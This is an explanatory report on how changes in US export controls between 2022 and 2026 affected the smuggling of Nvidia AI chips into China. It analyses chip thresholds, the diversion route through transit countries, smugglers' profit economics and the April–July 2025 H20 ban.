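# How changes in US export controls shaped AI chip smuggling to China, 2024 to 2025

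## AI chips, the US controls on them and how the controls changed

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China for national security reasons. The first restrictions came in August 2022, and a general rule followed that October. Since then, US officials have tightened and loosened the controls several times, and smugglers have built a trade in the chips that Chinese companies cannot buy openly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that this trade grew from 2024 to 2025, and attributed part of the growth to changes in the controls, though it is harder to tell how much. Some of the changes affected what Chinese companies could lawfully buy, others affected the rules for selling to third countries, and one much-discussed rule never took effect in practice.

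### Chips, servers and the preference for Nvidia

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, which mostly involves multiplying very large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia designed nearly all the smuggled chips known so far, and most belong to two of its generations, Hopper and Blackwell. Hopper includes the H100, H200 and H20, and the later Blackwell generation includes the B200 and B300. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a study from the Washington think tank IFP, the H200 is essentially an H100 with the same processing performance but more memory.

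Data centres rarely use such chips singly. They buy servers, here meaning machines that usually hold eight AI chips, and the black market mostly trades in the same unit. (Some reports on smuggling call such a machine a rack.)

Chinese companies, above all Huawei, make AI chips too, but Nvidia's are still worth smuggling because of their performance and software. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, from 2024, describes the H100 and the older A100 as the industry standard for training and running language models, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei cannot catch up. Developers write much of their AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Nvidia's annual report describes the further layers of software the company has built on top of it. A company that switches to another maker's chips has to adapt its code as well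 as replace its hardware.

The Council's paper argues for keeping the controls, and Nvidia has products to sell, so neither source is impartial. Buyers' behaviour is better evidence. In mid-2025 the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese black market, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. Nvidia was not permitted to sell the B200 in China.

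### How US law follows a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its main tool is the licence requirement, under which a seller must get government permission before shipping a chip. For the most powerful chips bound for China, BIS has mostly applied a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse licences by default and the requirement works as a ban.

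The rules cover shipments from the United States, re-exports, in which someone sends a chip from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country. A company in Kuala Lumpur that bought its Nvidia servers lawfully still needs a US licence to send them on to Shenzhen. This applies even though the chips were made in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in plants that depend on it. BIS extended this rule to more destinations in October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

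Since 17 November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply these chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A Chinese cloud company therefore cannot get round the ban by having H100s delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this rule still applies (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

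Sellers did not need a licence to ship chips to a company in Singapore with no Chinese parent. The October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to more countries because BIS was worried about diversion, which means sending a chip sold for a permitted destination or user to one that is not permitted. But the rule did not add Singapore or Malaysia, and BIS generally presumed approval for the countries it did add, except where the buyer had a Chinese parent. Singapore and Malaysia became transit countries, meaning that sellers could ship chips there and some of the chips went on to China. BIS imposed a licence requirement on them, and on Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, only in November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

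### Why the H20 was legal and the H100 was not

The first US restrictions on AI chips, in August 2022, affected the A100 and H100, according to a summary of Nvidia's annual report on the blog longform.social. In October 2022 BIS followed with general rules that required a licence for any chip that reached two thresholds, one for how fast it calculates and one for how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, and sold them lawfully to China for about a year. BIS then concluded that chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. Its October 2023 rule dropped link speed from the test, which ended legal sales of the A800 and H800, both of which the longform.social summary lists among the affected chips.

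The 2023 thresholds rest on two numbers. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and it catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers. For chips meant for data centres the limits are as follows:

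- The strictest tier covers any chip that scores 4,800 or more, and any chip that scores 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- A lower tier, below that density, covers chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could ship these to China after notifying BIS, which gave itself 25 days to review each notice.

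Nvidia designed the H20 to stay outside both tiers. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*, which gives it a score of 2,368 (296 times 8), just under the 2,400 threshold. Because that is still above 1,600, its density also had to stay below 3.2, which requires at least 740 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia used a large Hopper chip with only 78 of its 144 processing blocks active. Switching blocks off lowers the score without changing the area, so density falls too. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described the result as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

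The H100 is nowhere near the line. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's, and the H100 matches the H200, so both score above 14,000, roughly three times the 4,800 limit. (Some publications say nine or ten times the limit. They seem to count from 1,600, the lowest figure in the rule.)

These thresholds leave out memory, and the H20 has a lot of it, so how much weaker the chip is than the H100 depends on the task. Tom's Hardware puts it at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work. SemiAnalysis calculated from the specifications before launch that one of Nvidia's new China chips would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, which often depends more on memory speed than on raw calculation. The 2023 rule's omission of memory became important in April 2025.

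### The changes from 2022 to 2026

In the table, "tightening" and "loosening" describe what each measure did on paper.

| Date | Measure | Direction | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | First restrictions on AI chips | Tightening | Restricted sales of the A100 and H100 to China |
| 7 October 2022 (published 13 October) | First general AI chip rule | Tightening | Required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China |
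| 25 October 2023 (in force 17 November) | Revised thresholds | Tightening | Ended legal A800 and H800 sales; extended licensing to more countries and to Chinese-owned companies everywhere |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tightening | Set up licensing for AI chips worldwide, with compliance due from 15 May 2025 |
| 9 April 2025 | Licence requirement on the H20 | Tightening | Stopped sales of the main Nvidia chip still legal in China |
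| 13 May 2025 | Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule | Loosening | Announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it |
| July 2025 | Reversal on the H20 | Loosening | Reopened H20 sales to China, under licence |
| Early December 2025 | H200 announcement | Loosening | Promised H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule | Loosening | Replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips |
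| 31 May 2026 | BIS guidance | Neither | Confirmed that the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied |
| 16 November 2026 (in force 19 November) | Remote-access rule | Tightening | Required licences for chips going to five transit countries and to data centres abroad that supply much computing power to Chinese companies |

The two H20 decisions differ in form from the general rules. The government imposed the April requirement through a notice to Nvidia. In a filing to investors, Nvidia (2025) disclosed that officials had informed it of the requirement on 9 April and told it on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The notice covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds had not limited either kind of bandwidth. Officials cited the risk that the chips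 would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

The reversal of the ban is harder to date. Epoch AI places it in July 2025, but Nvidia reports in its annual accounts that the US government granted licences in August. For some weeks, then, the government had lifted the ban in principle, but Nvidia still had no licences to ship.

The gap between text and practice was far wider for the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued it in its last days, and the Commerce Department dropped it two days before companies had to comply. A year later, GAO, Congress's audit office, found in the legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still formally in the regulations. BIS rescinded it only in November 2026 and said then that it had never enforced it. The change listed for May 2025 therefore removed requirements that exporters had been preparing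 for but did not yet have to meet.

The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies into a different part of the regulations. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could not be sure the 2023 requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring describe BIS's May 2026 guidance as resolving that doubt. BIS said the requirement had applied throughout.

President Trump announced the H200 decision in early December 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS made it a rule on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule covers chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200. An exporter must certify, among other things, that US customers will not have to wait longer for their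 own orders and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before they are exported.

The decision opened a supervised route into China by allowing case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States itself. Licence applications to send China an H200 that is already in Malaysia, or to supply a Chinese-owned data centre outside China, still face a presumption of denial. Unsupervised routes used for smuggling remain illegal.

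BIS announced its latest rule in a press release (2026) on 15 November and filed the text for public inspection on 16 November. The rule appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It came well after the growth in smuggling from 2024 to 2025.

### The route into China

Smuggling here means physically moving chips into China in breach of the US controls, which excludes renting chips located in another country. The basic smuggling route has three steps.

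1. A company in a permitted country buys the chips, usually already built into servers. Nothing about the order need look unlawful, provided that the company conceals where the servers will go.
2. Someone ships the servers to China without a licence. This is the re-export that US law forbids.
3. A broker or dealer in China sells them to the company that will use them.

Epoch AI groups the first two steps as diversion and calls the third resale. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so investigators can look for smuggling at either one, in the records of foreign buyers or among Chinese dealers. The stages can be hard to separate when a Chinese user sets up the foreign shell company itself. Epoch AI then counts the handover from the shell company to the user as the resale.

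The risks differ a great deal along the route. People who sell restricted chips and send them to China break US rules, but receiving the chips there is legal, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Tom's Hardware, also drawing on the Financial Times, reports that anyone in China may trade them as long as the proper taxes, including import tariffs, have been paid. Epoch AI also treats resale inside China as legal. US rules require a licence for transfers within China too, but American investigators have little means of enforcing this there. This helps to explain why dealers in China advertise openly enough for reporters to find them.

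None of these accounts cites a Chinese statute, and two of the three rely on the same newspaper's reporting. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers had stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports. The officers first looked for the H20 and another chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules, and later for all advanced chips that breach the US curbs, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports*. Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, smugglers faced a greater risk from Chinese customs in late 2025 than a year earlier, although dealers further inland could still trade the chips lawfully.

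## What makes diverting a chip profitable

Most of the legal risk of smuggling servers into China falls on whoever buys them by lying about the servers' destination and then ships them out. Smugglers accept that risk because a Chinese buyer will pay more for a server than it costs in a permitted country. A change in US controls can widen or narrow this price gap, or change a smuggler's odds of profiting from it.

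Economists have analysed lawbreaking in terms of benefits and costs since the 1960s. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974) assumes that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as other people but face different benefits and costs. A server reseller in Singapore, for instance, would divert an order only if he expected to gain more from it than from a legal sale.

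### Expected profit on one server

For a single server the calculation is:

expected profit = (1 − q) × price in China − purchase price − handling costs − expected penalty

- The price in China is what the buyer pays when the server arrives.
- q is the chance that the smuggler loses the shipment on the way, whether to seizure, damage or theft.
- The purchase price is what the smuggler pays for the server in a permitted country, and losing the shipment does not bring this money back.
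- Handling costs include shell companies, staff, storage, false paperwork and freight.
- The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size in money. For a prison sentence, the size is whatever the smuggler would pay to avoid it.

Outsiders can only guess what share of chips smugglers lose and what handling costs they pay. Grunewald and Aird (2023) assumed in *AI chip smuggling into China* that smugglers would lose about 2% of their chips, with a plausible range of 0.1% to 12%. They reasoned that inspectors open about one in ten ocean containers and that officials in transit countries are not trained to tell controlled chips from others.

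Grunewald and Aird also estimated the cost of two ways to smuggle chips. In one, shell companies place many small orders with distributors, which adds about $4,700 to the cost of each chip, or $37,600 for an eight-chip server. In the other, smugglers run a real cloud company as a front, buy in bulk and divert most of the chips. A front costs far more to run, but it spreads the cost over thousands of chips, so it adds only $580 per chip, or about $4,600 per server. Freight comes to less than a dollar per chip in both cases, and most of the rest pays for people and premises. Grunewald and Aird acknowledge that these numbers rest mostly on intuition, and their range for the shell-company method runs from $93 to $410,000 per chip.

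### A B200 server in mid-2025

In mid-2025 a server with eight B200 chips sold for up to about $489,000 in China, roughly 50% above the US price, according to the Financial Times. That implies a purchase price near $326,000 and a gross margin near $163,000. The calculation here assumes that handling costs $30,000, a round figure within the range of Grunewald and Aird's two estimates, and excludes penalties for now.

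The smuggler then earns $133,000 on each server that arrives and loses $356,000 on each one that disappears, so it takes almost three deliveries to make up for one loss. The trade breaks even at a loss rate (q) of about 27%, where 489,000 × (1 − q) equals 356,000. At the 2% loss rate that Grunewald and Aird assumed, the expected profit is about $123,000 per server, a 35% return on the money spent.

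The profit depends heavily on the price in China. The table keeps the purchase price at $326,000 and handling at $30,000, and again excludes penalties.

| Premium over the US price | Price in China | Expected profit if 2% of shipments are lost | Expected profit if 10% are lost | Break-even loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $358,600 | −$4,600 | −$33,300 | 0.7% |
| 30% | $423,800 | $59,300 | $25,400 | 16% |
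| 50% | $489,000 | $123,200 | $84,100 | 27% |
| 75% | $570,500 | $203,100 | $157,500 | 38% |
| 100% | $652,000 | $283,000 | $230,800 | 45% |

If the price falls from $489,000 to $423,800, a drop of 13%, the expected profit at a 2% loss rate falls by more than half. Below a premium of about 9% the smuggler loses money even if every server arrives. A control that moves the Chinese price a little can therefore move the incentive to smuggle a lot. (The $489,000 is also the top of the reported range, so the typical sale probably earned less than this example.)

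The calculation also assumes that the loss of one server is independent of the loss of another and that the smuggler is indifferent to risk. A large operation might come close to this, but a broker who puts everything into one order cannot average a loss over many deliveries and will want a higher premium. Losses can also be linked, because an investigator who exposes a front company may end every later shipment through it.

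### What penalties add

The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As passed, the act allows criminal penalties only for wilful violations, with a maximum fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of the violation, though it reportedly hesitates to do so.

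If the relevant transaction is the $489,000 sale to China, the maximum civil penalty is $978,000 per server. If smugglers paid this maximum every time they lost a shipment, the break-even loss rate would fall from 27% to about 9%.

That version of the calculation is close to a standard model of illegal markets. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, study the drug trade and assume that smugglers who are caught lose their goods and pay a penalty. If p is the chance of getting caught, competition drives the price of the illegal good down to

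price = (cost of supply + cost of avoiding detection + p × penalty) / (1 − p)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − p) gives the profit formula above with profit set to zero. Besides bribes and false labels, the cost of avoiding detection includes being unable to enforce contracts in court and often having to do business in slower or clumsier ways that are harder to monitor. A buyer who pays for a diverted server and never receives it has little recourse, which is one reason to expect a premium even where seizures are rare.

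Becker observed in his earlier essay that people with judicial experience generally think the probability of conviction deters more than the severity of punishment, and that none of the prominent theories explained why. For smuggled servers, part of the reason may be that a higher chance of getting caught increases expected losses from both seizures and fines, while a larger fine increases only the losses from fines. At a 5% chance of getting caught, the smuggler's expected loss per server is $24,000 in sales lost to seizure and $49,000 from the maximum fine. Doubling the fine would add $49,000 to that expected loss, while doubling the chance of getting caught would add $73,000.

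Very few smugglers probably face these sums. Grunewald and Fist note that most people who move US technology illegally work outside US jurisdiction and rarely face criminal or civil penalties. For a broker in Kuala Lumpur with no American assets and no plans to travel to the US, the main risk may be losing the goods. An employee of an American server maker who helps arrange the sale has much more to fear from a US court. How much effort BIS can put into finding either of them depends on its resources, which are discussed later with enforcement.

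### Two kinds of tightening

A government can tighten export controls by removing a legal alternative to smuggled chips, which for Chinese companies may be a permitted Nvidia chip, a Chinese chip or computing rented abroad. When BIS stops sales of a permitted chip, some buyers turn to the black market. Smugglers' costs stay the same, but they can charge more, so they also start using routes that were previously too expensive or risky, and the volume of smuggling rises. The October 2023 rule removed the A800 and H800, and the April 2025 licence requirement removed the H20.

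Grunewald and Aird published their forecast in early October 2023, shortly before BIS issued that month's rule, when Nvidia could still legally export the A800 and H800 to China. They thought that there was little smuggling at the time and that a general shortage of AI chips caused most of it. They guessed that there would have been almost no smuggling of the banned A100 and H100 if Nvidia had supplied enough A800s and H800s to meet Chinese demand.

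The government can instead make smuggling harder by closing a route through a transit country, inspecting more shipments or raising penalties. Chinese buyers want as many chips as before, but each chip now costs more to deliver. Smugglers pass on some or all of the extra cost, so the price rises again, but this time volume falls because some buyers drop out.

Loosening reverses each effect.

| Change in policy | Price in China | Number of chips smuggled |
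|---|---|---|
| Removing a legal substitute | Up | Up |
| Restoring a legal substitute | Down | Down |
| Closing a route or raising penalties | Up | Down |
| Reopening a route or lowering penalties | Down | Up |

A rise in the black-market price could therefore mean either more smuggling or less. To tell which, one needs to know what the government changed or have an independent count of smuggled chips.

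The first two rows also assume that smuggling each chip gets more expensive as volume grows, for example because smugglers run out of easy suppliers and have to approach more suspicious ones. In the simplest model of Becker and colleagues, every unit costs the same to supply regardless of volume, so extra demand raises the volume but not the price. Real markets probably fall between these two cases, and the effect on price may depend on how long the ban has been in place. In the first weeks, dealers have only the stock already in China or on its way, so the price can jump before many more chips arrive. Later, new shipments may bring the price back down while smuggling continues at a higher level.

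Some measures both deter smuggling and encourage it. The November 2026 rule requires licences for transit countries, which raises smugglers' costs and should reduce smuggling. But it also restricts rented computing, a legal substitute, which should increase the demand for smuggling.

Black-market prices also move for reasons unrelated to the controls. A chip loses value when Nvidia releases a better one, and a worldwide shortage raises its price. Measuring the premium over the US price removes some of these effects, but not the effect of a surge in Chinese demand for AI.

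### Why revenue can rise while volume falls

When enforcement makes smuggling more expensive, its effect on smugglers' revenue depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1%. Demand is inelastic if purchases fall by less than 1%. For small changes, Becker and colleagues show that

percentage change in revenue = (1 + elasticity) × percentage change in cost

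The price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs is estimated at about −0.5. If enforcement raises costs and prices by 10%, people buy about 5% less and spend about 5% more in total.

A hypothetical trade of 1,000 B200 servers a year at $489,000 each is worth $489 million. If tougher inspections raise the price by 10%, to $537,900, smugglers facing a demand elasticity of −0.5 sell 950 servers and take in $511 million. With an elasticity of −1.5, they sell 850 and take in $457 million. Fewer chips reach China in both cases, but an investigator who saw only the revenue would conclude in the first case that smuggling had grown. This matters because prosecutors and journalists often describe AI chip smuggling cases by their dollar value.

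In a competitive market, smugglers spend any extra revenue on avoiding detection, replacing seized goods and paying penalties, so the average smuggler makes no more profit than before. Those who escape capture do earn more, because the price has to cover the losses of those who are caught. Controls can therefore be reducing the flow of chips even if a few smugglers are conspicuously rich.

Evidence on how much price affects demand for smuggled AI chips is only anecdotal. Grunewald and Fist cite the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on chip shipments were. A company in that position would keep buying if prices rose, while one that could manage with H20s or with rented chips in Malaysia could refuse to pay the higher price.

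If so, the two kinds of tightening interact. Removing a legal substitute adds customers to the black market and leaves them with fewer alternatives, so a later crackdown on smuggling routes will raise the price more and reduce the volume less than it otherwise would. The order of the measures may therefore matter as well as their strictness.

### Tariff evasion in China, and how a ban differs

Direct evidence on how smuggling responds to profit is hard to get because smugglers do not report their sales. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, indirectly measured a related offence, the evasion of Chinese import taxes. They compared the value of each product that Hong Kong reported exporting to China in 1998 with the value that China reported importing from Hong Kong. The two figures should match, but China's will be too low where Chinese importers hide goods or understate their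 value to avoid tax.

Fisman and Wei defined the evasion gap as the logarithm of Hong Kong's reported exports to China minus the logarithm of China's reported imports from Hong Kong. They tested whether the gap was larger for products with higher taxes (tariffs plus value-added tax). Across 1,663 products, each additional percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 3% wider. The data are noisy, and the average gap was negative because Chinese customs officers sometimes recorded goods that had only passed through Hong Kong as Hong Kong products. But the same tax applied either way, so importers had no reason to encourage this mistake more often for highly taxed goods. Fisman and Wei also compared changes in tax between 1997 and 1998 with changes in the gap and found a slightly smaller effect.

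Three of their further results bear on chips.

Tax rates had little effect on evasion up to about 34%, the median rate. Above that they had a marked effect, which tapered off at the highest rates. One explanation is that evasion has a fixed cost, so nobody bothers until the saving is large enough. Chip smugglers also have fixed costs, such as setting up a front company, so a modest rise in the premium might do little at one level and attract many new smugglers at another.

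Importers also declared highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes. In 1996, for example, the highest and lowest tax rates within narrow furniture categories differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the evasion gap was 64% higher at the top rate than at the bottom. China removed the reward for this kind of evasion in 1997 by introducing uniform furniture rates, and the difference between the gaps quickly shrank to about 3%.

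Finally, many imports were legally exempt from tariffs, and for fully exempt products the official tax rate had no effect on evasion. Importers avoided the tax legally instead of evading it, much as chip buyers use legal substitutes instead of smuggled chips.

The 3% figure does not apply to chips. It describes Chinese importers evading Chinese taxes on ordinary goods in the 1990s, whereas chip smugglers break a foreign government's rules, and under a ban there is no tax to pay. An importer who finds tax evasion too risky can pay the tariff and bring the goods in openly. This limits the smuggler's price, because no buyer will pay much more for an untaxed good than for a taxed one. A ban removes that limit, so the premium can rise to whatever the most eager buyers will pay.

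The H200 arrangement of December 2025 is closer to a tariff. If Nvidia has to hand over 25% of its revenue from a chip, it must charge a third more to keep the same net amount. A Chinese company that could get a licence and prompt delivery at that price would not pay a smuggler a much higher premium for the same chip. The arrangement therefore limits what smugglers can charge, but only if licences and chips are available.

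The missing-imports method would also be less reliable under a ban. Fisman and Wei could treat Hong Kong's export figures as roughly true because exporters there had little reason to misreport what they sent to China. A company in Malaysia that ships restricted servers to China has a strong reason to misreport them. Dealers have told reporters of shipments labelled as tea or toys, which look ordinary in both countries' records.

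Becker and colleagues find that taxing a legal good can reduce consumption more than the best affordable enforcement of a ban, even when some producers go underground to avoid the tax. A tax transfers money to the state, while under a ban the state spends money on catching smugglers and smugglers spend money on avoiding capture. The researchers conclude that when demand is inelastic, a ban is worth enforcing only if the harm from the good exceeds the benefit to its users. People dispute whether drugs meet that condition. US officials treat advanced chips in Chinese hands as a national security threat, so in their view the chips probably meet it and the model is not a reason to oppose the chip ban. Someone who thinks Chinese companies mostly use the chips for harmless commercial work would reach a different conclusion from the same model.

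### The small premiums of 2024

The premiums that journalists found in 2024 were lower than the B200's in mid-2025. Grunewald and Fist reviewed these investigations in June 2025 and concluded that smuggled chips were "not substantially more expensive" than chips bought legally in the United States. They put the median price in the reported cases at 1.3 times the list price. A 30% premium is small for a good that US law bars from export to China. The median is a rough guide because it comes from only a few reports, dated June 2023 to August 2024.

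Comparing smuggled and ordinary prices is also difficult. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. Grunewald and Fist give an ordinary price of about $30,000 for an H100. Part of that 67% difference pays for the rest of the server, including its processors, memory and networking equipment, so it is not all a smuggling premium.

The median still allows a rough calculation. At $30,000 each, eight H100s cost $240,000, and at 1.3 times that price they sell for $312,000. A smuggler with the same $30,000 in handling costs breaks even at a loss rate of 13%, before penalties. With no handling costs, the break-even rate is 23%. Unless smugglers were selling at a loss, most shipments must have arrived and few smugglers can have expected heavy fines.

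Low premiums also suggest that smugglers had little trouble getting hold of chips. They apparently did not have to outbid legitimate customers by much, and reported delivery times were a matter of weeks rather than months. The 30% lies close to the forecast of Grunewald and Aird, who had estimated break-even premiums of 25% for shell companies and about 3% for cloud fronts, averaged over A100s and H100s and without any allowance for fines. (Grunewald is a co-author of both papers, but the prices come from journalists.)

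If smugglers can buy and ship more chips at roughly the same cost per chip, competition keeps the price near that cost however many they sell. Smuggling can then grow a great deal without changing the premium, so a low premium is not a sign that few chips are being smuggled.

Demand could also explain the low prices. Chinese companies could still buy the H20 lawfully throughout 2024, and Nvidia shipped about a million of them that year, according to a Reuters report that Grunewald and Fist cite. This must have held down what buyers would pay for a smuggled H100. Some buyers may have paid no premium because they set up their own foreign shell companies and bought at the ordinary price. Smugglers may also have underestimated their risks in a trade that was still new.

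The rise from about 30% to about 50% by mid-2025 could reflect a fall in the supply of legal substitutes, but it could also reflect higher smuggling costs or the difference between the chips. The earlier figure is for the H100, which had been on sale for more than a year when reporters collected most of the prices. The later figure is for the B200, which was new and in short supply everywhere.

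## The H20 ban of April 2025 and its lifting in July

The 50% premium on the B200 dates from the end of a period when Nvidia could not sell the H20 to China. US officials told the company on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence for the chip, and on 14 July Nvidia announced that they had promised to grant licences. In just under fourteen weeks, the United States had removed a legal substitute for smuggled chips and then agreed to restore it. This is the closest these controls have come to an experiment. If the analysis of incentives is right, smuggling and black-market prices should both have risen after April and fallen after July.

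The dates of the ban and its lifting only roughly mark the period when H20s were hard to buy legally. In late March H3C, one of China's biggest server makers, warned customers that its H20 stock was almost gone and supplies from abroad were uncertain, according to TrendForce's *China's Major Server Maker Reportedly Warns of NVIDIA's H20 Shortage* (2025). Some buyers therefore had reason to look elsewhere before the ban. In July, Nvidia announced only that it was applying for licences and hoped to start deliveries soon, and the licences did not come until August.

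### What the Financial Times found

On 24 July the Financial Times published an investigation of the black market during the ban, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who had direct knowledge of the deals. It concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the April tightening. Reuters reported the findings but could not verify them (Singh, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*). Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces sold H100s, H200s and B200s, and several started selling B200s in May to companies that supply data centres for Chinese AI groups.

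The trade was fairly open. According to DIGITIMES, vendors promoted the chips on social media and offered testing and after-sales support. The newspaper's pictures showed advertised boxes with the logos of the server makers Supermicro and Asus, and both companies denied knowing how their products had got there (Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*).

One of the biggest sellers was an Anhui company called Gate of the Era, which its owners had set up in February. It sold B200s in ready-built servers at up to $489,000 each, and it and its affiliates had sold nearly $400 million worth since mid-May, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. At the July prices that comes to some 800 to 950 servers, or roughly 7,000 chips, in about ten weeks. The servers came from Supermicro, though the Financial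 Times found no evidence that Supermicro was involved in smuggling them. (US prosecutors later charged one of its co-founders in a separate case.)

A single seller accounts for about 40% of the $1 billion. The total is a minimum because it covers only sales that the reporters could trace. Epoch AI estimates that this equals about 24,000 chips, assuming slightly more than half were B200s.

### Who bought the servers

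The buyers were mostly third-party data-centre operators, which own servers and sell computing power to other companies, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*. The largest Chinese technology companies mostly could not buy this way because they do business abroad and have more to lose from US penalties, and because Nvidia would not service smuggled machines in their data centres. A year later, industry sources told Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) of Reuters that many Chinese technology companies still avoided holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions.

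The H20 ban could have increased smuggling partly through demand for rented computing. A large company that lost access to the H20 was unlikely to order B200s from a dealer in Anhui, but it could rent more computing from an operator inside China, which would give the operator a reason to buy smuggled servers. Smaller companies and the operators themselves could switch to smuggled chips more directly.

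Nvidia responded to the investigation by saying that building data centres from smuggled products is "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because data centres need service and support that it provides only for authorised products. It also told the newspaper it had no evidence of any chip diversion. Nvidia had an interest in playing smuggling down, because members of Congress were proposing to make chips trackable after sale.

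The claim about support can be partly tested, because a repair trade had developed to provide it. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story published the day after the investigation, describes about a dozen specialist companies. One in Shenzhen could repair up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and simulated customers' data centres in a room with space for 256 servers. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. A second charged about 10% of a chip's original price. Industry sources said chips generally run for two to five years before needing repair.

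Repairing all eight chips in a server at the first company's top rate would cost 160,000 yuan, about 5% of what a B200 server sold for in July. This estimate may be too low for B200s, since the repairers mostly worked on older H100s and A100s, and it excludes lost computing time and software support. Even at 10%, repairs would cost much less than the premium buyers were already paying. Operators in China had no lawful way to buy a B200, so they could not choose an authorised server over a smuggled one, even though Nvidia is probably right that it would be a better purchase.

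The first company began repairing AI chips in late 2024, and according to Reuters, the repair industry began to grow rapidly then. Many restricted chips must therefore have been in China months before the H20 ban.

### The response to the reversal

Within ten days of Nvidia's announcement, distributors told the Financial Times that black-market sales had fallen noticeably (Notebookcheck). They expected demand for the most advanced chips to continue, and one said that with profits this large, people would always find a way (Engadget).

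This drop is the best evidence from the episode that legal and smuggled chips compete. The same dealers were selling the same products a few days apart, and no other known change in that period would have discouraged buyers. The US Commerce Department was discussing new controls on countries such as Thailand, possibly starting in September, but that gave buyers a reason to buy sooner.

This evidence is still weak. The distributors gave no sales figures, and ten days is a short period in a market where a single order can be worth millions of dollars. It is also unclear whether buyers had given up on smuggled chips or were only waiting. A buyer who expects to get a legal chip in a month loses little by postponing an illegal purchase, and may still make it if the legal chip never arrives.

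### How far an H20 can replace a B200

The distributors saw lower sales but lasting demand for the best chips, which makes sense because the chips suit different work. Training depends mostly on processing speed, as IFP explains, while running a finished model depends mostly on memory speed, where the H20 is much stronger.

Each server in the table has eight chips. Industry sources told Reuters in July that an H20 server would probably cost more than 1 million yuan. The B200's specifications come from SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H200*.

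| | H20 server | B200 server |
|---|---|---|
| Price in China, July 2025 | just over 1 million yuan | 3 to 3.5 million yuan |
| 8-bit operations per second | 2,400 trillion | 36,000 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 32 terabytes a second | 64 terabytes a second |
| Operations per million yuan | 2,400 trillion | 10,300 to 12,000 trillion |
| Bandwidth per million yuan | 32 terabytes a second | 18 to 21 terabytes a second |

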